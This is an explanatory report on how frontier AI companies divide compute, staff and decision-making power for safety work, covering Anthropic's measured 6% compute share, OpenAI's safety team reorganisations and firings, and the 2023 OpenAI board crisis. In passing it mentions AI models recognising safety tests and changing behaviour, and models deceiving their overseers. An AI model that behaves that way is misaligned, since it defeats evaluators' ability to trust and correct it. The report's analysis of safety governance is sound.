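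It is unclear how far this applies to other companies, or to OpenAI today. The team's situation was unusual. It existed for ten months, and one of its two leaders was absent for about half of that time after trying to remove the chief executive. McGrew and Murati have also left OpenAI, and the company has since reorganised both research and safety. At Anthropic, some co-founders lead safety work, so a similar request might go to someone who already wants to grant it.

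Reporters could write about a broken promise because OpenAI had published a percentage and people who resigned were angry enough to talk. Outsiders would probably never find out if Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceX turned down every request from a safety team that had no public promise, or if a team somewhere got all the chips it asked for.

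## Measured shares of compute and money

Outsiders could never check OpenAI's 20% promise, because the company didn't publish how much compute its safety work received. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its own safety work received about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in one week of July. None of the other four companies appears to have released a comparable number. The 6% figure is therefore the best measurement available, though other honest ways of counting would have given quite different results.

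### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic released the figure on September 17, a few days after Dario Amodei had called for AI companies to slow down together. In the same post, Anthropic also measured how much of its research is done by AI and how closely it oversees its AI agents. Wheatley reports that Anthropic explained its methods so that other frontier companies could take the same measurements.

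Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its AI R&D compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. Infobae lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of safety work.

The measured shares depend heavily on the rule for classifying work that serves both safety and capability. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni reports that Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced both equally. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the fullest press account of the method, gives a stricter rule, under which no work that advances both counts as safety. Soni's version is probably closer to what Anthropic did, since a journalist summarising a long post is more likely to drop the word "equally" than to invent it.

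Anthropic also left out the compute for its safety classifiers. It called the 6% conservative because of these two exclusions. That is fair given the rules for what to count, but none of the press reports explains who applied those rules to the week's jobs. For its separate measure of how much research AI does, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal documents and Slack messages, then had Claude study how people did them and another Claude model grade how automated they were. If Anthropic sorted its compute in a similar way, a borderline project's label could depend on how a researcher had described it in a message to a colleague.

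IT之家 adds that Anthropic considers the measurements prototypes and thinks comparisons between companies would need common methods and independent checks. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations do some of that checking, but for now the 6% is the company's own count.

Six percent is a substantial amount of money. Anthropic's compute bill averaged about $1.5 billion a month in the first half of 2026, and at least 66% of it went on training, research and internal use. Six percent of that part is roughly $14 million a week, enough for six of the experiments described earlier, which each used 1,000 chips for a month. "Internal use" includes Claude's work for sales and other departments, which makes this estimate too high, but Anthropic's bill was growing, so the first-half average is probably too low for July.

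### What the 12% refers to

Press reports differ on what Anthropic's second figure, 12%, measures. Soni reports that safety work took 12% of the compute used for research that AI carried out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, Infobae and IT之家 give the same meaning. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead gives 12% as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research on any subject. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

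The 6% figure is almost certainly safety's share of AI-driven research. Five reports in four languages, all published within about a day of Anthropic's post, agree on this. EconoTimes published its version more than five weeks later. Ghaffary's numbers are compatible with the majority reading, but the wording is loose in two places. It refers to monitoring, which is only one kind of safety work, and to "computing resources", which could mean all of Anthropic's compute. If safety research took 6% of all compute, it would take about 9% of research compute at a company that uses two-thirds of its compute for research.

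On the majority reading, the two percentages also limit how much research compute AI agents could have been using. AI-driven research can't have taken more than about half of it, because at half, its safety projects alone would account for the whole 6%. If it took 30%, safety work got only about 3.4% of the other 70%, which went to research that people still directed. Safety's share of that human-directed compute was therefore less than 6%, and perhaps much less.

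Anthropic's figures don't show what causes the gap. Training the next big model uses a large number of chips and probably doesn't count as AI-driven research, which may lower safety's share of the compute outside that category. Safety researchers may also hand more of their experiments to agents than their colleagues do. Under either explanation, the 12% would reflect how different teams work and would not be evidence that Anthropic's agents, or the people supervising them, favour safety.

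### How the definition changes the share

As an invented example, suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute in a week and uses 600 for research. Of the research compute, 36 units go to projects purely about safety, 60 to mixed projects that serve safety and capability equally, and 504 to capability. Training the next model takes 300 of the 504. Outside research, the company uses 40 units to run safety classifiers.

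| What the company counts as safety | What it divides by | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Pure safety research (36) | All compute (1,000) | 3.6% |
| Pure safety research (36) | Research compute (600) | 6% |
| Pure safety research and classifiers (76) | All compute (1,000) | 7.6% |
| Pure safety research and half the mixed work (66) | Research compute (600) | 11% |
| Pure safety research (36) | Research compute without the next model's training (300) | 12% |
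| Pure safety research, all the mixed work and classifiers (136) | All compute (1,000) | 13.6% |
| Pure safety research and all the mixed work (96) | Research compute (600) | 16% |

The highest share in the table is more than four times the lowest, although the company's allocation of compute is the same in every row. The company could publicly defend any of these figures. Mixed work accounts for most of the difference, because even a modest amount of it is large compared with the 36 units of pure safety research.

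The 6% row is the most useful for seeing who wins when teams compete for research chips. It excludes customer use, which is a separate matter, but includes training the next model, because executives could have given those chips to a safety team. It understates the company's safety work if the mixed projects are good ones. Someone worried about misuse of today's models would care more about the 40 units for classifiers, which the 6% excludes.

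People who want to slow AI development are now trying to settle what counts as capability work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather mislabel harmless work as capability work than let capability work be labeled as something else. They note that the simplest rule a company couldn't get around would count everything it does as capability work, but they reject that rule partly because they want companies to be free to spend their remaining compute on safety. They also think it matters little how a rule labels work that uses hardly any compute. That makes sense for measuring the speed of AI progress, but it could leave a small team that studies models by hand out of the count.

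A strict rule has the same advantage when a company is defending its safety record, because the company gains by relabelling a borderline project as safety, whether it wants to appear to be slowing down or to be keeping a promise like OpenAI's. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish a breakdown of their compute every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects outside capability research. The projects would be chosen at random, with those that use more compute more likely to be picked, and an outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Readers could then judge whether the projects described were labelled correctly.

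Even a good audit might be too imprecise to measure a share as small as Anthropic's. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% when a company is trying to cheat. If that means six percentage points of the company's compute, the error would be as large as the share Anthropic reported. Such an audit could confirm that a company had cut capability research from about 65% of its compute to 20%, the kind of change Dean and Larsen have in mind, but it couldn't show whether safety research had received 4% or 8%.

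### What the other companies have published

The closest OpenAI has come to giving a current figure was in August 2026, when it put the extra compute for new safety monitoring at about 20%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure is unrelated to the 20% OpenAI promised in 2023, because an overhead is normally a percentage of the work that needs it. If OpenAI had 1,000 units of compute and monitored jobs that used 300 of them, the monitors would need another 60 units, or 6% of its total compute. If it monitored jobs that used only 100 units, they would need 20, or 2%.

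OpenAI's overhead figure is also not comparable to Anthropic's 6%. It covers a safeguard that runs alongside other work, while Anthropic's figure covers research and leaves out one of the company's large safeguards. The 1% to 2% that insiders reported for the Superalignment team is not comparable either, because it covered a single team.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX do not appear to have published what share of their compute goes to safety. Any ranking of the five companies by how much compute they give to safety relies on guesses for at least four of them.

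When a company doesn't publish the share of its resources that goes to safety, that is weak evidence that the share is low, and no evidence about which of the silent companies gives safety the least. An old argument in economics is that a company with a high share would gain by publishing it, so outsiders should suspect that companies that don't publish have lower shares. The argument works best when every company measures the same thing and disclosure has no drawbacks, and neither is true here. Rivals could learn something about a company's plans from its compute figures, and a company that used Anthropic's strict rule could look worse than one that chose a looser rule.

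Outside estimates cover total research spending but not safety's share of it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion paid for research and experiments other than the final training of released models. Epoch AI could not separate this work by purpose, because an estimate based on chips and money doesn't show whether a test checked if a model hides bad behaviour or if it writes better code.

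### Safety in company accounts

Financial filings are more reliable than blog posts, because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits and regulatory action, but they are much less specific about safety. US accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development, but not how much of it goes to safety.

Anthropic's prospectus separates compute and infrastructure from the company's other costs, and the cost of serving customers from that of training and research. iDNES.cz's *Naše technologie je pro lidstvo existenční riziko. Společnost Anthropic míří na burzu* reports that Anthropic plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on cloud services, compute and other infrastructure in the coming years. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors that a model may recognise a safety test and change its behaviour in response. Press coverage of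 the document mentions no line for safety that would show how much of the spending goes to solving this problem.

An amended version of the prospectus includes a figure that complicates any count of a team's resources. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that in April 2026, Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, exceeded its monthly spending on staff for the first time. The comparison excludes stock pay, and those prices presumably overstate what the usage costs Anthropic. Even so, the value of this usage grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

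Staff use Claude to run experiments, process training data, and automate evaluations and safety audits, so how much a safety team can use it may soon matter as much as how many researchers the team has. Ten people who can run thousands of agents may get more done than thirty who have to ration them. Whoever sets the limits on Claude use controls a resource that would not appear in a staffing budget or a list of training jobs. The 12% figure is the closest thing to a public measure of safety's share of Claude use.

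Amodei regards heavy spending on internal research as ordinary business. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI listed Anthropic's "massive" internal compute spending to speed up AI research among the company's departures from caution. Amodei replied that this spending, like the chip deals on Calvin's list, predated his call for a slowdown. His reply answers the charge of hypocrisy but does not justify the split between safety and capability.

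Accounts are even less helpful for companies that do more than AI. Meta reported spending about $44 billion on research and development in 2024, which covered its apps and headsets as well as its models. A safety budget of $400 million would have been less than 1% of that and impossible to find in the accounts. SpaceX's accounts combine AI with rockets and satellites, and the company does not appear to have given investors a figure for AI safety.

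### Grants to outside researchers

AI companies and their affiliates also give money away, sometimes for safety work. These gifts get more publicity than internal budgets, but they don't provide any chips to the companies' own safety teams.

The largest pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which promised at least $1 billion in grants in 2026. That is less than 1% of its stake in the company, which was worth $130 billion in October 2025. AI safety is only one of the causes the Foundation supports, so the money could go mostly to others, such as curing diseases, and may not fund any alignment experiments. The Foundation's board controls this money, whereas the company's executives control the research compute, so even large grants would not be evidence that a safety researcher inside OpenAI could get 1,000 chips.

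OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research led by the UK's AI Security Institute. That is a large sum for a university group, but it would pay for only three or four of the 1,000-chip experiments. On the rough estimate above, Anthropic's safety research used $7.5 million worth of compute in about four days.

Anthropic has also given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which Amodei cites as one of the costly things the company has done for the public good. The stock could be worth far more than any grant mentioned here. But the fund is for outside giving, so counting it as internal safety spending would greatly overstate the resources of Anthropic's safety teams.

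An executive who needs chips for a product launch can take back internal compute halfway through an experiment, but not a grant. Outside researchers are also freer to publish results that embarrass the company. However, they usually lack access to its unreleased models, which money alone can't buy. They can study how models deceive their overseers in general, but only someone inside can check the model that the company plans to release next month.

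### Who chose the 6%

Two companies could both report that safety work used 6% of their research compute, but for very different reasons. In one, the chief executive might offer the safety lead 10%, and she might use only 6% because she can't hire people fast enough. In the other, the safety lead might ask for 15% and the head of research might approve only 6%. Dean and Larsen want companies to log the owner of every research job, which would at least show whose jobs used the compute, though it would not show that the second safety lead had asked for more.

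A change in safety's share of compute is also ambiguous, because its effects depend on where the extra chips come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, if the company takes chips for safety from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it takes them from capability research, those capabilities arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait for better models. Which option is better for customers depends on how much they stand to gain from the finished technology. If the gain is large, they lose less by giving up some service now than by waiting.

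In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers early on lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. These results depend heavily on the assumptions, including Gan's choice of starting risks, but they suggest that a company could do a lot for safety without cutting capability research.

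A published share would barely show whether a company took compute for safety from customers or from capability research. In the invented company above, doubling pure safety research from 36 to 72 units with compute taken from customers raises its share of research compute to 11.3%, because the research total grows as well. Taking the compute from capability research instead raises the share to 12%. The second choice is a much better test of a safety leader's influence, because only then does somebody have to tell the people who train models that they are losing chips. If figures were rounded to the nearest percentage point, outsiders would need the amounts for customers and capability research to see which group had lost compute.

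Anthropic's figure is also uncertain because it covers only one week. Safety teams may need many more chips just before a release than a month earlier, and one large training run can lower their share by raising the total. If the invented company's safety teams used 36 units in most weeks and 90 in the week before a launch, their share would rise from 6% to 15% with no change in policy. There is no sign that Anthropic picked a flattering week, and 6% is not an obviously flattering number. Anthropic says it will keep publishing such measurements, and a year of them would show how much the share varies. It also expects its numbers to change if AI companies agree to slow down together.

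The compute available for safety work can grow even as its share of the total falls. If a company's research compute triples in a year while safety's share drops from 6% to 3%, its safety teams have 50% more compute than before. The increase helps if the teams are studying the same problems as last year, but it may not be enough if the company has used the rest of its new compute to build models that are much harder to test.

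The most charitable explanation for a low share is that safety experiments are cheap, and some evidence supports it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project from April 2026 in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. At that price, $14 million a week would pay for more than 750 such projects each week, and a lack of good ideas would limit the safety teams long before a lack of compute did.

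The agents' result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Finding out why, or checking whether an improved method works on a full-sized model, could cost as much as the $2.2 million experiment or more. A safety team is most likely to need someone else's approval for expensive follow-ups like these. A company that paid for hundreds of small safety projects and refused the large ones would report a low share for safety and could truthfully say that most of its safety research is cheap.

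## Safety staff: hiring, reorganisation and resignation

A company can weaken a safety team without cutting its compute by leaving jobs on the team unfilled. Outsiders can track staffing more easily than compute, because people announce new jobs, sign letters and explain publicly why they quit.

### Who approves a post, and where safety teams report

None of the five companies appears to have published who approves new safety posts. The chief executive sometimes gets involved in the most senior appointments. In December 2025 Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness at OpenAI, at $555,000 a year plus equity. That salary is about a quarter of the cost of the 1,000-chip experiment described earlier, so pay is probably not the main obstacle to hiring. A new researcher who wants to run several such experiments a year would cost the company much more in computing than in salary.

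Approval for less senior posts probably follows the reporting line. Suppose a company has ten new research posts, and the group that trains models asks for eight while the safety lead asks for five. If the safety lead reports to the head of research, he can give her two, and the chief executive sees only an agreed plan for ten posts. If she reports to the chief executive, he hears both sides. She may still get two, but the chief executive, who has formal authority, is more likely to know what the other three hires would have done. Her boss also judges her performance, which may affect how hard she argues.

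OpenAI now places its safety teams under research. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, with Saachi Jain as interim head. Jackson Chen reports that Mark Chen presented this as a way to integrate safety with frontier model development. Glaese presumably reports to Mark Chen, which would put at least two managers between a safety team and Altman.

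| Company | Senior safety leader | Reports to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Saachi Jain, head of safety | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety | Press reports of a July 2026 memo |
| Anthropic | Jan Leike, alignment | Jared Kaplan, chief science officer | One unnamed source in TechCrunch, May 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Anca Dragan, vice president for AI safety and alignment | Not public | Her title on a July 2026 open letter |
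| Meta | Summer Yue, director of alignment and risk | Not public | Her title on the same letter |
| SpaceX's AI unit | None identified | Not public | None |

The Anthropic entry may be out of date. If it is still accurate, Anthropic's alignment researchers also answer to an executive responsible for building models, so the two companies differ more in who holds that post than in structure. Kaplan would be hard to overrule because he is a co-founder.

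### How many people work on safety

The best-known count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024. He said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that only about 16 were left by August. He had no published staff list and had been gone for four months, but the departures Goldman names make his figure plausible. She lists eight people besides Leike and Sutskever. Adding Kokotajlo makes 11 of the roughly 14 he thought had gone, if he counted all of them among his 30.

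Lilian Weng, who led OpenAI's Safety Systems group, gave a much larger figure. When she left in November 2024, she wrote that the group had more than 80 scientists, researchers and policy experts. She and Kokotajlo could both be right, because he counted people who studied the long-term risks of AI much more capable than today's, while her group also worked on making current models safe for customers.

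| Count | How it was made | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About 30, falling to 16, at OpenAI in 2024 | Kokotajlo's recollection | Partly guesswork, with no published list |
| More than 80 at OpenAI in November 2024 | Weng's own account of her group | Includes policy experts and work on current products |
| About 25 in Superalignment at its end | Press reports | One team only |
| Growth of 39% in 2023 and 37% in part of 2024 at Google DeepMind | The AGI safety team's own statement | No starting number |

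The only figure for OpenAI's research staff to compare with these comes from Mark Chen, who put the lab at about 500 people in 2025. Sixteen people would be about 3% of that, and 80 would be 16%. Both percentages are rough because the staff counts are from 2024 and the total is from 2025.

Google DeepMind's growth rates mean that its AGI safety team nearly doubled in less than two years, which could be from 10 people to 19 or from 50 to 95. Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX do not appear to have published a count of their safety staff. Outsiders could count the names on safety papers or search professional profiles, but papers often have authors from other institutions.

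Headcount is also a poor measure of skills. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there who had worked on the safety of aircraft or nuclear reactors. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, which quotes his essay at length, also quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who agreed that people in AI had not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields. A shortage of compute can't explain OpenAI's lack of this expertise, because the company could have fixed it with a few dozen hires and very little compute.

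### What happened to OpenAI's later safety teams

After Superalignment, the next team to close was AGI Readiness, which advised OpenAI on how well the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving to work independently and publish more freely. That was his choice, but it is less clear who decided not to replace him. The team's economists moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, its other members moved to various teams, and some projects went to a new Mission Alignment team under Achiam. Much of the work was therefore reassigned, at least formally, but Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, left the following month and gave the end of the team as one of her reasons.

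Mission Alignment lasted until February 2026. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'*, cites the newsletter Platformer as reporting that OpenAI had reassigned the team's six or seven employees. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. Achiam continued to study the effects of AI as chief futurist, but OpenAI did not disclose where the others went, so outsiders can't tell whether they kept their projects. Panda calls this the second time OpenAI had disbanded a core safety unit, a count that omits AGI Readiness. However, Mission Alignment worked on keeping the whole company to its stated purpose, and its closure probably freed very few chips.

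Like the OECD, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, but OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biological risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

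The work clearly moved, but Constantin objects that no single team now sees the whole picture. That could also affect resources. A cybersecurity lead will ask for chips for cybersecurity tests, and a biology lead for biology tests, but no lead is obviously responsible for testing whether a model combines several dangerous skills. Jain could ask for chips for that test herself, if she has the time and Glaese agrees.

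### Why people left in 2024

Kokotajlo complained mostly about influence, whereas Leike and Saunders complained about compute. He told Goldman that people who thought mainly about AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over which risk research it published. He thought his colleagues were "individually giving up", though he could not speak for all of them. He also noted that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

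At least one of the eight people on Goldman's list publicly gave a different reason for leaving. When the co-founder John Schulman moved to Anthropic in August 2024, he wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. He may have said this out of politeness, as people who resign often do, but given his account, we can't treat all 14 departures as complaints.

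Even honest complaints can mislead when the people who make them are not a random sample. Suppose half of a 30-person team thinks it is badly short of resources. If 60% of the dissatisfied half and 20% of the satisfied half leave, nine of the 12 leavers are dissatisfied. A reporter who interviewed all the leavers would conclude that three-quarters of the team had been dissatisfied, while one who interviewed the 18 who stayed would put the share at a third. Satisfied people who leave also seldom write long posts about it, which skews public accounts further towards the dissatisfied.

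Comparing Kokotajlo's figure with departures from other departments would help to interpret it, but OpenAI has not published departure rates by team. If the company lost nearly half of its other researchers in the same months, his figure would mostly reflect a turbulent year.

### Two warnings from Anthropic and one from OpenAI

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 drew far more attention than any of these. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but were racing to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

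Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, rather than on safety research, and had been at Anthropic for only four months. In an interview reported in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that it would cut corners as the pressure grew. His resignation is therefore evidence about the company's direction from someone who saw closely how it builds models, but it is little evidence of how Anthropic divides its compute.

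His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, publicly agreed with him. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He did not complain about resources either. There is no public report that he has left since, so his case is good evidence that a safety leader at Anthropic can voice alarm without losing his post.

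Robinson went further on The Ezra Klein Show. "It's not that we haven't got the resources", he said of alignment, but that nobody knows how to solve the problem. Robinson wrote safety reports and did not run large experiments, so he may not have known which requests for chips managers refused. But he had just quit in protest and had good reason to mention any shortage he saw. These statements suggest that the 2024 complaints about compute can't be assumed to hold in 2026, when the best-known critics objected mainly to pace and culture.

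### Employees who stayed

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need. CNN's article, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), presented the letter as a call for a slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* distinguishes the two and notes that people could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come.

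The letter had support from management. Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Mark Chen all signed it, as did Meta's chief AI scientist, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it. Several of these people can move chips to safety work on their own authority. Their signatures make it hard to argue that any underfunding of safety happens because executives have never thought about the risk. The letter attributes each company's reluctance to slow down alone to competition, which is a convenient explanation for executives but may well be true.

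Employees were blunter when reporters did not name them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to them, many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

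Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but too few to establish how common these fears were among staff. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it, and some of the sources may work elsewhere. The fears were about releasing and training models, so the story is better evidence of distrust in how executives would use their power to stop training or a release than of refused requests for chips.

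Safety staff who stay also have reasons to keep quiet. Confidentiality rules cover compute budgets, and employees have to stay for their stock to vest. Coxon left before any of his had vested, so he had no stake in Anthropic's valuation. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement although he expected to lose his equity as a result. Most employees with a mortgage would find it hard to do the same.

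In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which gave its staff another reason for caution. Its research leaders wrote that the three had violated policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the full note, in which the leaders also mention a breach beyond what the researchers described but give no details. Balesni said on X that the three had lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests, as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

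Outsiders can't settle who is right without the findings of OpenAI's investigation, but Korbak's account shows how the reporting line works in practice. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR. She may have made the decision or only delivered it. Wang warned her former colleagues that they could be next if they worked closely with outside safety groups. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, some of those colleagues will probably hesitate to tell an outsider that their team is short of chips.

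### Can scarce researchers bargain for more?

Experienced safety researchers are rare, and rival companies want to hire them. Leike and Schulman moved to Anthropic within months of each other, so OpenAI lost their work to a competitor. Leike's remark that the 20% promise helped to retain people suggests that OpenAI saw the risk of losing them. Strategic contingencies theory also predicts that companies should find it hard to refuse such researchers' requests.

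Resignations can also draw public attention. Coxon's post had more than 125 million views, according to Mint. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of interest in AI risk in the following days, which grew when chief executives called for a slowdown. The newsletter writer Alberto thinks the resignation helped make it easier for Amodei to publish his essay on pacing AI, but also cites the summer's hacks and the American companies' lead over their rivals. Amodei might have published the essay even if Coxon had not resigned.

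Most of the evidence that safety staff lack bargaining power comes from what happened to their teams. Kokotajlo's colleagues left OpenAI one by one, without a shared demand that the company could have met, and there is no public sign that those who stayed got more chips as a result. A researcher can use a rival's offer to win a higher salary or a project of her own, but the offer does less for her colleagues. If she leaves, they have one fewer advocate when managers next divide the budget.

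The scarcity of safety researchers may not last either. If Claude agents can do alignment research as cheaply as they did in Anthropic's April 2026 project, executives may worry less about losing a researcher who runs experiments. Companies would still need people who can tell whether the agents' results are right, and those people might become more valuable.

The clearest evidence that safety teams can get resources by threatening to resign would be a team that was refused chips, threatened to leave, and then got them. No such case is public, though the company would have little reason to publicise one, as would researchers who wanted to use the threat again.

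## Conflicts and pauses that tested who decides

Open conflict is unusually good evidence of who has real authority. When a chief executive and a head of safety both want to stop a training run, outsiders can't tell which of them could have stopped it alone, but when they disagree, the outcome shows whose decision holds. Similarly, in Aghion and Tirole's model, formal rights matter only when informed people disagree. Open conflict is rare, though, and the disputes that become public are probably the most bitter, so they may be a poor guide to how a company settles an ordinary disagreement over 1,000 chips.

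### The board's five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, including Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nobody seriously disputed their right to do it, but Altman returned five days later after employees protested, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts.

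The best evidence of the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman comes from sworn testimony in Musk v. OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Toner testified that the board had no single reason for the dismissal. According to Fortune (2026), she described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his "resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Mira Murati complained that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman attributed the dispute to misunderstandings and denied trying to deceive the board (ABC7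 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

McCauley testified that she had trusted OpenAI's nonprofit structure to resist investors, but that it needed leaders who kept the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). By late 2023, the directors doubted what their chief executive was telling them. A board in that position can still dismiss the chief executive, but it can't do much with its right to approve or reject plans, because it depends on him to explain them.

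The directors then found that they could not make anyone work for Altman's successor. Altman spent the next days at his house in San Francisco, where he set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", according to a New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quotes. He said he was on the phone more than twelve hours a day. McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been a coup. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it, and testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

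Microsoft made the employees' threat credible. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new research group, and the letter's signatories wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier at the time, so it could offer researchers chips as well as salaries. Without that offer, 700 people would have had to find new jobs separately, and most would have lost access to the compute their work needed.

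Investors also pressed for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been arranging to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Employees who signed the letter might have been loyal to Altman, worried about OpenAI's mission, or worried about losing the money from the sale. The trial testimony is much more informative about the directors' motives than about the investors' role.

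Employees therefore held most of the real authority over the company, as long as they acted together and had other jobs to go to. Most of them did not work on safety, and the safety researchers who left in 2024 left one at a time.

Toner and McCauley left the board after the reinstatement. Rosie Campbell, a member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. The new board commissioned an inquiry into Altman's dismissal, but directors received its findings only in oral briefings. Altman told The New Yorker that every director who joined after his return had received a briefing, but a person with direct knowledge called that claim a lie.

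### Safety reviews and resources in the trial record

Campbell described a clear failure of OpenAI's safety process. Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through its search engine Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal review body separate from the board of directors, had evaluated the model. According to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*, she thought the model itself posed little risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before its technology became more powerful.

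The directors learned of the episode by accident. The New Yorker reports that Altman briefed them for many hours without mentioning it, and that an employee took McCauley aside as she left the meeting. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the release in India among the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal. The review body had a formal right to examine the model, but a business partner with its own chips and product could release it anyway.

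Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, about this, and Schizer answered that no nonprofit board should tolerate such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, was responding to allegations that Molo still had to prove, so his answer is not evidence that Altman skipped a review.

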